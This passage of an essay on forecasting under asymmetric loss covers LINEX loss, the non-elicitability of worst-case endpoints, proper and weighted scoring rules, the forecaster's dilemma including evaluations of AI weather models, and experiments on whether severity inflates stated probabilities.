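| 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | $4 \times 10^{-31}$ |

Every credence between zero and 93% is consistent with some positive $a$. A reader who knows only that the forecaster fears underprediction more than overprediction therefore learns an upper limit on the credence and nothing else.

Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) argue in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* that a reader who wants to know the asymmetry cannot identify the loss function from a track record of forecasts and outcomes, however long, because many different loss functions have the same optimal forecast. A long enough record can identify the feature of the distribution that the forecaster reports, such as the mean or a particular percentile, but only if the shape of the forecaster's beliefs changes.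 In one of their simulations, the forecast is always a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean of a normal distribution, and it fits equally well as the 40th percentile and as a lopsided version of the mean.

The river example has the same ambiguity. With normal beliefs, the town's report of 42 feet is optimal under LINEX loss with $a = 1$, but also under piecewise-linear loss if the loss per foot of underprediction is 5.3 times the loss per foot of overprediction. These two loss functions give different optimal reports only when the uncertainty changes. With a standard deviation of 3 feet, the optimal report is 44.5 feet under LINEX loss and 43 feet under piecewise-linear loss.

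Real forecasters may not keep the asymmetry constant, either. Schmidt and colleagues analyzed 2,192 daily rainfall forecasts for London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and firmly rejected constant asymmetry. The forecasts had a larger upward bias when they predicted extreme rain. Some of the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth also had a larger upward bias when predicted growth was strong. A reader who estimated the asymmetry on ordinary days would then apply the wrong correction to extreme forecasts, which matter most.

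For a rare disaster, the track record may be nearly useless anyway. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.93 every year for twenty years and the levee holds each time. If the forecaster's credences match the real frequencies, this record almost rules out a credence of 50%, which would give twenty quiet years in a row a chance of about one in a million. It does not help the reader choose between 0.09% and $4 \times 10^{-31}$, because both make twenty quiet years very likely.

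Gneiting recommends that anyone requesting a forecast either disclose the scoring function beforehand or name the feature of the forecaster's beliefs they want. Readers of an extreme forecast need the same information.

### What survives in the limit

In the limit as $a$ goes to infinity, the forecast is $M$, the highest outcome the forecaster hasn't ruled out, and the probabilities can't be recovered from it, however many digits are reported. A reader given a limiting forecast of 60 feet still learns that the forecaster considers 60 feet possible and nothing higher, which might be how the town first learns of a dam upstream. But the forecast is the same whether the dam has an even chance of failing or one chance in a trillion.

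For a yes/no event, the report carries even less information, since it is 1 for any credence above zero. Few careful forecasters would give exactly zero to anything they can coherently describe, so a reader could predict the report of 1 before asking for it and would get no information from it.

Normal beliefs are a partial exception. The forecast goes to infinity as $a$ grows, but at a large finite $a$ a reader can still recover the variance from the formula $\mu + a\sigma^2/2$. For the two rivers compared earlier, with variances of 4 and 9, the forecasts at $a = 10{,}000$ are 20,040 and 45,030 feet. Dividing by $a/2$ gives 4.008 and 9.006, so a reader who knows $a$ learns the variances almost exactly. The forecasts also depend on the means, 40 and 30 feet, but to recover a mean to within five feet the reader would need to know the variance to within 0.001.

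Two reports for different values of $a$ avoid this problem. If the forecaster for the town's river reports 42 feet for $a = 1$ and 48 feet for $a = 4$, the difference of 6 feet equals 1.5 times the variance, so the variance is 4 and the mean is 40. More generally, $\exp(a f^*)$ equals $E[\exp(aY)]$, the moment generating function, and its values over any interval of $a$ where it is finite determine the entire distribution. Reporting $f^*$ across such an interval would therefore disclose all of the forecaster's probabilities. The information is lost when the forecaster reports only one number, for a penalty so steep that the number barely depends on those probabilities.

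### Why no finite score singles out the worst case

Someone might accept all this and still want $M$ itself, just as engineers ask for the worst flood that could happen. Is there a way to score forecasters so that each does best by reporting the true upper endpoint of their beliefs?

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some scoring function makes it the unique best report for every set of beliefs under consideration. The mean is elicitable because it is the unique best report under squared error. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that the upper endpoint is not elicitable.

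Their proof starts with a forecaster who is unsure between two sets of beliefs. Suppose that without a dam failure the river crests at 40 or 46 feet, and that with one it crests at 60. If the forecaster gives the failure probability $\lambda$, the upper endpoint of the forecast distribution is 60 for every $\lambda$ above zero, because the endpoint of a mixture is the larger of the two endpoints. Brehmer and Strokorb call any feature of a distribution that behaves this way a max-functional.

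Now suppose there were a scoring function that made the endpoint the unique best report, with lower scores being better. A forecaster sure that the dam will hold would expect a strictly better score from reporting 46 than from reporting 60. Say the advantage is 3 points. A forecaster sure that it will fail would expect a strictly better score from 60, say by 5 points. Expected scores are averages, so for a forecaster in between, the advantage of reporting 46 is

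$$3(1-\lambda) - 5\lambda.$$

This difference falls linearly from 3 to −5 and is zero at $\lambda = 3/8$, where the two reports tie. But the endpoint is 60 at that $\lambda$, so 60 should score strictly better than the other report. Using other numbers moves the tie without removing it, so no such scoring function exists.

In this example, the forecaster expects a better score from 46 feet than from 60 whenever $\lambda$ is below 3/8. A forecaster who knows about a small chance of dam failure and cares only about the score would therefore do better to report 46 feet than the worst case.

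The upper endpoint passes the usual test for elicitability even though it isn't elicitable. The test requires that if two distributions share a value of the feature, any mixture of them has that value too, and mixing two distributions that both end at 60 feet gives another that ends at 60. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) lists such tail features, along with the mode, as cases that pass the test but aren't elicitable.

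The theorem doesn't cover the infinite loss discussed earlier, because its proof subtracts one expected score from another, which requires both to be finite. If any underprediction has an infinite loss and overprediction has a finite loss per foot, $M$ is the unique best report whatever the probabilities are. But this loss is a poor way to compare forecasters. After a 60-foot flood, a forecaster who reported 59 feet and one who reported 40 would have the same infinite score.

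Under LINEX loss with a finite $a$, the optimal forecast does depend on the probabilities. At $a = 10$, it is 59.9 feet if the dam has an even chance of failing, 58.6 feet at one in a million and 57.2 feet at one in a trillion, while the endpoint is 60 in all three cases. LINEX loss elicits $f^*$ by construction wherever the expected loss is finite. That $f^*$ is elicitable also follows from a theorem, which Gneiting credits to Kent Osband, that any one-to-one transformation of an elicitable feature is elicitable. The mean of $\exp(aY)$ is elicitable, and $f^*$ is that mean converted back into feet.

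Insurers know the same formula as the exponential premium principle. *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) gives the general form of the scores that elicit it, under mild conditions and with a score of zero for a perfect forecast:

$$\phi(e^{aY}) - \phi(e^{af}) + \phi'(e^{af})\,(e^{af} - e^{aY}),$$

where $\phi$ is strictly convex. Choosing $\phi(t) = -\ln t$ gives LINEX loss with $b = 1$. Choosing $\phi(t) = t^2$ gives the squared difference between $e^{aY}$ and $e^{af}$, which looks nothing like LINEX loss but has the same optimal forecast. This is a concrete case of the ambiguity that Schmidt and colleagues describe.

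Each $f^*$ in the sequence is elicitable, but the limit, the upper endpoint, is not. Some features that aren't elicitable by themselves can still be computed from ones that are, as the variance can from the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$. But Brehmer and Strokorb show that if the possible endpoints have no common upper bound, no finite list of elicitable features determines the upper endpoint, provided each feature changes continuously as the weights of a mixture change. Means meet both requirements, and so do percentiles in ordinary cases.

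### Scoring the whole distribution

Perhaps forecasters should be asked for a complete probability distribution instead of a point forecast. The reader could then look up where the distribution ends. Statisticians score such forecasts with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their actual beliefs.

Brehmer and Strokorb prove that this doesn't solve the problem. A forecast can mix the true distribution with a small weight $\lambda$ of another distribution that has a higher endpoint. Under any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, the mixed forecast's expected score is worse than the true distribution's by at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times a fixed amount. This difference goes to zero as $\lambda$ shrinks, but the mixed forecast keeps the higher endpoint.

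The difference can be tiny under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative probability curve and the outcome, in feet for the river. Suppose the dam cannot fail, but a forecaster gives failure one chance in a million, which raises the forecast's endpoint from 46 feet to 60. The forecast's expected CRPS is worse by 0.00000000002 feet, less than the width of an atom.

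*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using many scoring rules at once doesn't make the method work. Suppose a collection of rules could always distinguish the true distribution from every forecast with a higher endpoint. Then there would be no limit to how badly the collection could score a forecast whose endpoint was even slightly too low. It could detect that a tail was wrong, but it couldn't rank two forecasters who were both somewhat wrong, and such ranking is the main reason for having scores.

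Less ambitious questions about the tail can be answered. *Beyond the record* (2026) evaluates AI weather forecasts with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond a past record. This tests how much probability a forecaster puts above a fixed height, say 50 feet, without needing to know where the distribution ends. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, divide the largest observations by a high threshold and score the ratios. Their method can rank forecasts by how heavy the forecasts' tails are, but it assumes a power-law tail with no upper endpoint.

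Allen and colleagues propose a check they call tail calibration, which compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold, and by how much, with what the forecasts implied. It works for quantities such as rainfall, but not for a yes/no catastrophe, because the definition fails if the outcome has a positive probability of equaling its maximum.

### Checking a worst-case figure against outcomes

Suppose two consultants give a town worst-case flood crests of 60 and 90 feet. A crest of 61 feet would refute the lower figure, but a crest below 60 would refute neither, and no crest of any height could show that 90 was too high. A forecaster can therefore overstate the worst case without any observed flood ever showing that the figure was too high.

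American dam builders have used a figure of this kind for more than 75 years. They design high-hazard dams for the "probable maximum precipitation", which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, duration, storm area and time of year. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound, and noted that storms have exceeded some of the estimates. It proposed redefining the figure as a depth with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded.

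That change replaces an endpoint with a percentile, which is elicitable, although the probabilities involved are too low to determine from a century of rain gauge data. It also brings in the annual chance of exceedance, which the old definition left out. The National Academies roughly estimates that chance, for current estimates, at between one in 10,000 and one in ten million. If it were one in 10,000 at all of the country's roughly 16,000 high-hazard dams, about two dams a year would face catastrophic failure. At one in ten million, about one dam would face it every 600 years.

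## Does a heavier penalty distort reported probabilities in the same way?

A town that doesn't trust worst-case heights can ask its hydrologist for the probability that the levee will fail, and threaten a heavy penalty if it fails after the hydrologist reported a low probability. Whether the penalty distorts the report depends on how it enters the score. Some penalties are unbounded, yet the hydrologist still does best to report the probability they believe. But if the town multiplies the score by a large factor whenever the levee fails, the best report rises towards 100% as the factor grows, much as the LINEX forecast rises towards 1.

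### The logarithmic score

Let $p$ be the forecaster's credence that the levee will fail and $q$ the probability the forecaster reports. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is $-\ln q$ if the levee fails and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it holds:

| Reported probability | Penalty if the levee fails | Penalty if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
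| 0 | Infinite | 0 |

The penalty for dismissing a failure that then happens has no ceiling. The expected penalty is

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which holds only at $q = p$. A forecaster with a credence of 1% expects a penalty of 0.056 from reporting 1%, 0.092 from reporting 0.01% and 4.56 from reporting 99%. Exaggerating is far more expensive here than playing the danger down.

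The logarithmic score is therefore proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. It is also strictly proper, so every other report does worse, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The Brier score, which is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, is strictly proper too. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) traces the idea to Glenn Brier in 1950 and I. J. Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

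An unbounded loss therefore doesn't produce a degenerate report by itself. The infinite loss discussed earlier applied to every report below 1, so a forecaster could avoid it only by reporting 1. The logarithmic score can be infinite only for a report of exactly 0 or 1, so any report in between avoids an infinite loss.

The logarithmic score has unlimited penalties for both misses and false alarms, but honest reporting can be optimal even when only the penalty for misses is unlimited. One such score is $-\ln q - 1 + q$ if the levee fails and $q$ if it holds. A false alarm has a penalty of at most 1, while the penalty for a miss is unlimited. The expected penalty is $-p\ln q - p + q$, which is smallest at $q = p$. This score is Gneiting's general form for the mean, with $\phi(y) = y\ln y$.

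Under all of these scores, raising the report slightly from $q$ reduces the penalty for a failure $(1-q)/q$ times as much as it increases the penalty for a false alarm. This ratio is 1 at a report of one half. Under LINEX loss with $a = 10$, it is 148 at the same report, so a forecaster with a credence of only 0.7% would report one half.

### Multiplying the score when the catastrophe occurs

Now suppose the town takes any strictly proper score and multiplies it by an outcome weight $w$ if the levee fails. Write $S(q,1)$ for the original penalty after a failure and $S(q,0)$ for the penalty otherwise. The forecaster expects

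$$wp\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

Dividing by $wp + 1 - p$ doesn't change which report is best, because that number doesn't depend on $q$. The result is the expected penalty for someone whose credence is $wp/(wp+1-p)$. The original score is proper, so that is also the best report:

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp+1-p}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight multiplies the odds by $w$. The best reports are:

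| Credence $p$ | $w = 100$ | $w = 10{,}000$ | $w = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.9990 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

The formula also applies to scores with a limited penalty. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so with $w = 100$ the weighted penalty never exceeds 100, yet a forecaster with a credence of 1% should report about 50%. Under the unweighted logarithmic score, which has no upper limit, the same forecaster should report 1%.

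As $w$ grows without limit, the best report approaches 1 for every credence above zero, but a low credence slows this more than it does under LINEX loss. When $w$ is large, the report falls short of 1 by about $(1-p)/(wp)$. If an unlikely event becomes a thousand times less likely, $w$ must be about a thousand times as large to produce the same report, whereas under LINEX loss a moderate increase in $a$ is enough.

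A reader who knows $w$ can divide the reported odds by it and recover the credence. Without $w$, the reader knows only that the credence is no higher than the reported probability, assuming the weight is at least 1. Two reports with the same weight still show how much the forecaster's odds have changed. If the report moves from 50% to 67%, the reported odds have doubled, and so have the odds the forecaster believes. When the weight is large, rounding removes this information too. At $w = 1{,}000{,}000$, every credence above about 0.02% is reported as 100% to the nearest percentage point.

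A weighted report can also make officials count the same harm twice. Suppose evacuating causes a loss of 1, an unprepared flood causes a loss of 100, and evacuating prevents the whole flood loss. Officials should then evacuate when the chance of a flood exceeds 1%. If the forecaster has already applied a weight of 100 and officials compare the report with 1%, they will evacuate when the forecaster's credence is only about one in 10,000. Scores can take losses into account without this distortion. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes rules that statisticians have adapted to a decision maker's utility and that remain proper.

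### Weighted scores for a whole distribution

The same distortion affects a forecaster who reports a full distribution of river heights. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, studied scores that emphasize part of the range. They showed that multiplying a proper score by a weight $w(y)$, which varies with the outcome $y$, makes it improper. If the forecaster's beliefs have density $g$, the best report is the density

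$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}.$$

The forecaster multiplies each height's density by its weight, then rescales so that the total probability is 1. With $w(y) = \exp(ay)$, these are the exponential weights behind the LINEX forecast. If the beliefs have a heavy tail, the integral of the weighted density is infinite, so it cannot be rescaled to 1 and the formula gives no density.

A simpler weight equals 1 for crests above some height $r$ and 0 for the rest. The best report then assigns zero probability to crests below $r$, even if the forecaster is almost certain the crest will be below $r$.

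### The forecaster's dilemma

People apply that weight whenever they judge forecasters only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the resulting problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Forecasters can either report what they believe and look incompetent when disaster comes, or always predict disaster.

Their most striking example is the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In their account, prosecutors put seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in November 2015 but upheld the official's sentence, which a court had cut to two years.

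The published version of *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017) notes that even the best earthquake forecasts give low probabilities. Their skill is in showing when a small chance has become several times larger. A seismologist who correctly raises the chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100 has learned a great deal, but will look wrong if the earthquake happens. If courts and newspapers examine only the forecasts that precede earthquakes, a forecaster who wants to look right should always predict an earthquake.

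Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster ignores it and always reports the overall mean, zero. The average absolute errors over 10,000 outcomes were:

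| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes, which are the ones that attract attention. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because the unpredictable part happened to be large. The ideal forecast averages about 0.7 for them, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast and so averages about 3.2, which is 1.1 too high.

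A forecaster who knows nothing about the predictable part could do still better on the extreme outcomes by reporting 2.06, the average of the highest 5%, every time. The expected squared error on those outcomes would be about 0.14, compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist in the simulation.

The selection misleads less when the outcome is more predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that when the forecaster can predict most of the variation, the ideal forecast scores best even when only extreme outcomes are evaluated. The dilemma is therefore most serious for earthquakes, economic crises and other events that forecasters can barely predict.

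The same effect appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model that let volatility change over time had the best CRPS (lower is better), scoring 0.143 for the current quarter compared with 0.167 for a simpler model. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, the simpler model looked better, with 0.214 compared with 0.236. Judged on those quarters alone, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

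A forecaster who correctly predicts a rare disaster may even deserve less trust. Lerch and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Denrell and Fang examined economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

The dilemma complicated a dispute about whether AI weather models can predict record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that AI models predict it less well than a physics-based model. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The physics-based model generally did better when they scored only the records that occurred, but it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead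 times when they also counted false alarms.

The physics-based model predicted 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of those predictions were false alarms. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted 0.38 times as many as occurred, and 29% of those were false alarms. Aurora missed 73% of the heat records and the physics-based model missed 47%. Scoring only observed records penalizes Aurora for its misses but ignores false alarms, which were most of the physics-based model's errors.

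Much of the difference comes from training. Developers usually train such AI models to minimize squared or absolute error, which rewards a forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes. Such a forecast rarely reaches a record, even when it contains useful information about the chance of one. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested for that information by converting each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities in the same way. In most settings, the AI models' forecasts were more informative about extremes than those of the physics-based models.

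### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Someone who cares mainly about floods can emphasize them without rewarding exaggeration. The CRPS is the Brier score for the question "will the crest stay at or below $z$?", added up over every height $z$. Gneiting and Ranjan attach the weight to the height in the question instead of the height the river reaches:

$$\int w(z)\,\big[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big]^2\,dz.$$

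Here $F(z)$ is the reported probability that the crest stays at or below $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for each question is proper, and weighting it by an amount that doesn't depend on the crest leaves the best answer unchanged, so the total is proper too.

Take the invented town, where the river has a 10% chance of cresting at 46 feet instead of 40. Suppose the town cares only about heights above 45 feet, and the forecaster reports a probability $q$ of the 46-foot crest. The threshold-weighted score is $(1-q)^2$ if the flood comes and $q^2$ if it doesn't. The average scores are:

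| Report | Flood years only | All years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

The alarmist gets a perfect score if the town scores only the flood years, but over all years the alarmist's score is ten times as bad as the honest forecaster's.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulation. With all the weight on the range of the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 and the extremist's was 0.575. The score excludes everything below the threshold, so *Beyond the record* recommends checking the ordinary CRPS as well. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) combines weighted and unweighted scores when training a model.

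Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) supplied one. Its version of squared error uses Gneiting's general form, with $\phi(y)$ equal to the square of the amount by which $y$ exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. With a threshold of 45 feet, a forecast of 44 feet before a crest of 46 has a penalty of 1, and a forecast of 46 before a crest of 44 has a penalty of 3. The mean is still an optimal report, even though the penalty for the false alarm is three times as large. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues used this score for their comparison and warn that it may not suit people for whom a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm.

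Probability forecasts avoid that difficulty, and recent AI weather models produce them by generating many possible futures. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) set heat thresholds from past records before looking at the outcomes, then scored every case. Three days ahead, the better of two AI models improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% over the physics-based ensemble. Heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, but 0.97 times as often as that AI model predicted.

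*Beyond the record* also found that AI models predict record heat better than the physics-based ensemble, but it attributes part of their advantage to the ensemble predicting too many records that exceed the old ones by a wide margin. The two studies checked forecasts against different datasets and looked at records of different sizes, so they don't settle which way the ensemble errs.

For a single yes/no catastrophe, the only question is whether the event happens, so threshold weighting multiplies the whole score by a constant. Like $b$ in LINEX loss, that constant does not change the best report.

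### The cost in statistical power

Under a proper score, honest reports do best on average, but a short record may not show which forecaster is honest. Suppose the levee has a 1% chance of failing each year, and one forecaster reports 1% while another reports zero. In each quiet year, the Brier score gives the honest forecaster a penalty of 0.0001 and the other no penalty. A single failure gives the honest forecaster an advantage of 0.0199, enough to offset 199 quiet years. But the chance of no failure in twenty years is 82%, and in that case the forecaster who reported zero has the better record.

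Threshold-weighted scores often have this problem because few observations reach the range they emphasize. In one experiment, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts. One was an equal mixture of the true distribution and a normal distribution, and the other was purely normal. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS favored the mixture, the better forecast, less often and the normal forecast more often. When no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gives less probability to the region above it always gets the better score.

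The unweighted logarithmic score also has theoretical support in some cases. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test can distinguish them better than one based on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests. Adding up unweighted logarithmic scores yields almost the same test. Weighting discards evidence from ordinary outcomes, and that evidence can help show which forecaster understands the river.

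That argument assumes that performance on ordinary outcomes matters. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that a forecast can be good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere, and that only a weighted score will show its usefulness there. Some weighted scores also use more of the evidence than others. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* treats all outcomes outside the region as one event but keeps the full shape of the distribution inside it, and reports that this makes tests more powerful. Even so, a test can't assess the shape of the distribution in the region unless some outcomes fall there.

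## Do people's stated probabilities of disaster rise with the stakes?

Most people who state a probability of disaster aren't scored on it. A researcher who answers a survey question about human extinction, for example, won't be penalized for a wrong answer, but may still regard an underestimate as the worse mistake, perhaps because others might rely on the number when deciding what to do. Psychologists have tested whether concerns like this raise the probabilities people state. In the best-controlled experiments they sometimes do, but only by a few percentage points.

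### Severity and vague probabilities

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, proposed that people adjust their estimates to avoid the more costly error. Part of the evidence came from experiments by Weber and Hilton (1990), in which people turned phrases such as "slight chance" into numbers. Most people gave a higher number for a slight chance of stomach trouble than for a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either gave the higher number for skin cancer.

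Weber argues that "slight chance" covers a range of probabilities, and that people choose a number from the higher part of the range when underestimating would do more harm than overestimating. Someone who underestimates the chance of cancer may skip checkups and die, whereas someone who overestimates it loses little more than the time spent on unnecessary checkups.

Weber applies the same idea to prices. Suppose a mechanic values a used Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might give that estimate a weight of 70%, for an average of $2,150. In a model by Birnbaum and Stegner, a buyer who worries about overpaying then subtracts a fraction of the $500 gap between the estimates, and a seller adds the same fraction. If the fraction is a quarter, the buyer's estimate is $2,025 and the seller's is $2,275. The adjustment grows with the gap between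 the estimates, just as the optimal margin in a LINEX forecast grows with uncertainty.

Weber and Hilton found that severity reliably raised people's numerical estimates in only some of their scenarios. Severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of severity from the effect of what people know about frequency.

### The orchard experiments

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) avoided this problem by showing participants the probability. Each participant saw a grid of 2,236 colored cells representing the trees in an apple orchard. Yellow cells were trees with bad apples. One group read that these apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. The other group read that the apples were merely sour. Both groups estimated the chance that the daughter would pick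 a bad apple if she chose a tree at random.

Everyone saw the same three grids. Fewer than 5% of the cells were yellow in one, exactly 50% in another and more than 90% in the third. Participants took only a few minutes, too little time to count the cells, so they had to estimate. Since the grids were the same for everyone, any systematic difference between the groups' estimates had to come from the story.

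The group that read about poison gave higher estimates. Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, then again with different colors and more closely matched stories, and found the effect each time. Their test statistics imply these average differences:

| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Poisonous minus sour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | About 5 points |
| Exact repeat | 100 | About 3 points |
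| New colors and matched stories | 227 | About 3 points |

We can use outcome weights to compare these effects with the limiting case. A weight of 1.2 raises a forecast from 50% to 55%, and a weight of about 1.5 raises one from 13% to 18%. A forecaster with a weight of a million would have reported nearly 100% for all three grids.

The participants made a larger error unrelated to poison. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, the group that read about sour apples gave an average estimate of 13%, which implies odds at least 2.8 times the true odds. People overestimate small proportions even when little is at stake, so a high estimate of a small risk is weak evidence that the person is worried about the consequences.

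### Whether anyone can still act

Harris also ran two experiments in which a bomber low on fuel had to drop its bomb. Participants judged from a map whether the bomb would land in a river, where it would not explode, or on land. The land was a crowded city for one group and empty fields for the other. This time severity had no detectable effect on their judgments, even though the bomb would kill everyone in the city.

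One difference is that the pilot had no choice left to make, whereas the farmer could still keep the daughter away from the trees. This could matter because an underestimate does harm only if somebody might rely on it. Harris and colleagues tested this explanation by telling all participants that the apples were poisonous and varying what the farmer could do. One group read that the farmer had run out of ways to protect the daughter. The other read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might hurt her, and wanted their estimate to help with the decision. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average.

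A final experiment varied both severity and control. Participants estimated the chance that debris from air force training flights would fall on either a crowded town or a wasteland. Their estimates were higher for the town when the air force was still choosing a training site and had asked for the estimate, but not when it had no other site available. However, the overall interaction between severity and control was not significant, so this experiment alone is only modest evidence that control matters.

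The fence experiment also counts against a simpler explanation, that frightening outcomes seem more likely. The daughter's death was equally frightening in both versions of the story, and psychologists usually associate fear with having less control. If fear were raising the estimates, they should have been at least as high when the farmer could do nothing.

Control may also explain Weber and Hilton's mixed results. In one of the scenarios where severity reliably raised the numbers people gave, someone was deciding whether to have a flu shot with possible life-threatening side effects. In most of the scenarios without a reliable effect, a doctor simply told the patient what might happen in the next year.

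The orchard experiments don't show whether participants believed their higher estimates, but a 1999 bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese suggests that people can sincerely believe such estimates. Buyers and sellers of a used truck privately guessed the other side's limit, and their guesses were biased in the direction that asymmetric loss predicts. When the other side later revealed its real limit, some participants still believed their own guess and concluded that the other person was lying. If the stakes can change what people believe, asking for an honest answer won't remove the bias.

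### A rival explanation

Vosgerau (2010) proposed in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* that having a stake in an outcome causes arousal, which people mistake for a sign that the outcome is likely. Unlike the asymmetric-loss explanation that Harris and colleagues defend, this account predicts higher estimates for good outcomes as well as bad ones, whether or not anyone can act on them. Vosgerau reported support from four studies, one of them with soccer fans.

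Later evidence has not supported the theory. De Molière and Harris tried to reproduce the effect in 2016 and failed, and their Bayesian meta-analysis favored no effect, according to FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in an online catalog of replications. Harris had a competing theory, so a replication by someone else would be more persuasive.

Other research on good outcomes also counts against the idea that higher stakes raise probability estimates. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the research on whether wanting something makes people think it more likely, and found limited evidence that it does. Harris used the same grids to represent boxes that might contain a prize, and participants gave no higher estimates for a diamond-encrusted Rolex worth £9,820 than for a £9.99 paperweight.

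### Rain forecasts

Weather forecasts offer a better test in one respect, because anyone can compare them with what happened. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts put the chance of precipitation at 23.2% on average, but precipitation fell only 18.0% of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points from April to September.

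The bias was largest at low probabilities. In its same-day forecasts, The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. The forecast odds were about 4.3 times the observed odds.

Low chances of rain may be overstated because viewers mind getting wet without warning more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. But a constant penalty for missing rain doesn't fit the same-day forecasts between 40% and 90%, which were close to the observed frequencies. With an outcome weight of 4.3, a forecast of 50% should mean rain about 19% of the time. Under LINEX loss with an $a$ of about 2.6, which turns 5.5% into 20%, it should mean rain about 21% of the time.

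Bickel and Kim suggest that the forecasters' software may be responsible. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would match the new description. It counted any chance up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent.

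The bias had mostly disappeared a few years later. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, studied 12.8 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010, leaving out same-day forecasts. The Weather Channel's forecasts averaged about 1 point too low, although its next-day forecasts from October to March were still 3 points too high.

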